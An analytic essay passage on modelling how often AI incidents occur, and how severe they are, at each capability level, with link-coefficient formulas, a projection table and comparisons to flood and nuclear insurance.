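Small incidents can inform the frequency of large ones only if both come from the same process. If losses above some minimum follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$, and the typical loss grows by a factor $e^g$ with each doubling of capability, the link coefficient for severe incidents is

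$$b_{\text{severe}}=b_{\text{all}}+\alpha g.$$

$b_{\text{severe}}$ is about 0.26 if $b_{\text{all}}$ is 0.15, as estimated from the yearly totals, $\alpha$ is 1 and losses grow 12% per doubling. Trout and colleagues argue that the worst cases are getting worse, and contrast an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025. A few prominent cases can't establish $g$. They may also have little in common with each other or with an attack on a power grid, much as summer cloudbursts are a poor guide to floods from melting snow.

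Developers evaluate models before release, so test results for a new capability level can be available before any harm occurs at that level. Insurers could use the scores as a proxy for loss data, as Trout and colleagues recommend, but the analyst would still have to estimate how test failures translate into losses.

### Stating risk per capability level

Flood analysts can estimate floods at a given warming level without forecasting when that level will be reached. AI analysts can likewise estimate severe incidents at a given capability level. The table uses a link coefficient of 0.262 ± 0.15 and a current horizon of 12 hours, and its ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the link.

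| Time horizon | Doublings from today | Incidents relative to today | 5–95% range | Date on a 4-month doubling time | Date on a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2 | 1.7 times | 1.0 to 2.8 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 190 hours (5 working weeks) | 4 | 2.9 times | 1.1 to 7.7 | 16 months | 28 months |
| 770 hours (over 4 months) | 6 | 4.8 times | 1.1 to 21 | 2 years | 3.5 years |
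| 3,100 hours (about 1.5 years) | 8 | 8.1 times | 1.1 to 59 | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |

People who disagree about the pace of AI can use the same middle columns. A company can also attach a precaution to a row, so that it acts when the capability arrives rather than when a forecaster expected it to. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls for statements of this kind, in which a given benchmark score implies, with stated confidence, that yearly damage will exceed a given sum. It criticises current company frameworks for setting capability thresholds without measuring the risk at each one.

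The method's gain again depends on $b$. At six doublings, fixing the capability level removes 31% of the variance when $b$ is 0.262 and 71% when it is 0.69. Fixing the level does not reduce the error in the link, which grows with every row.

As with warming levels, the method also assumes that the route to a level doesn't matter. But if a 770-hour horizon arrives in 3.5 years instead of two, defenders have 18 more months to fix software. The number of users will also differ, as will the number of cheaper models that have caught up with today's frontier.

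Finally, someone must judge when a capability level has been reached. METR's lowest estimate put GPT-5.6 Sol below the level in the table's first row, and its highest put the model above the level in the second.

### Whether to build the model now

The best reason to build the model now is that it shows which measurement would be most useful. In the worked example, halving the error in the link coefficient would cut the variance by 57%, while halving the error in the capability forecast would cut it by 23%. If $b$ is 0.69, the cuts are 24% and 53%, respectively. The AI field puts much more effort into forecasting capability than into recording incidents together with usage, so if the worked example's lower value of $b$ is right, much of that effort is going to the less useful measurement.

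Data can also show that a numerical forecast is wrong, which isn't possible with a prediction that risk will rise "significantly". As Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper, if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no effect, reviewers know they must revise it.

Trout and colleagues write that by the 1970s insurers were pricing nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy despite having very little data. This precedent is less encouraging for AI than it seems. By their estimate, the cycle of developing a technology and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents, so AI loss data go out of date much faster. They expect models based on past losses to lag behind the technology.

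If no AI-assisted attack has ever killed a thousand people, we cannot estimate $b$ for attacks that severe from the record, however many minor incidents it contains. Three years without such an attack would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate of up to one a year. The remaining options are to use expert judgement or stress scenarios.

Experts can use knowledge that incident databases don't contain, such as which step of an attack is hardest. But they also have to estimate the link coefficient, and the cyberattack study found wide disagreement at the capability levels furthest beyond today's. A stress scenario doesn't require probabilities. An insurer might ask what it would lose if one of the three companies that supply over 80% of deployed AI models failed for a week. From the answer, it can work out how much capital it needs to survive, but not how much to spend on making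 the failure less likely.

The fitted model suits frequent, moderate incidents in fields where someone counts usage. Expert judgment and scenarios are a better guide to unprecedented incidents, but the model can still be used to check expert forecasts. For example, a forecast that severe incidents will increase tenfold over the next six doublings implies a $b$ of 0.38, or 47% more incidents per doubling. If each doubling takes four months, severe incidents should roughly triple within a year. That prediction can be checked against the next year's count if reporting and safeguards have stayed the same.
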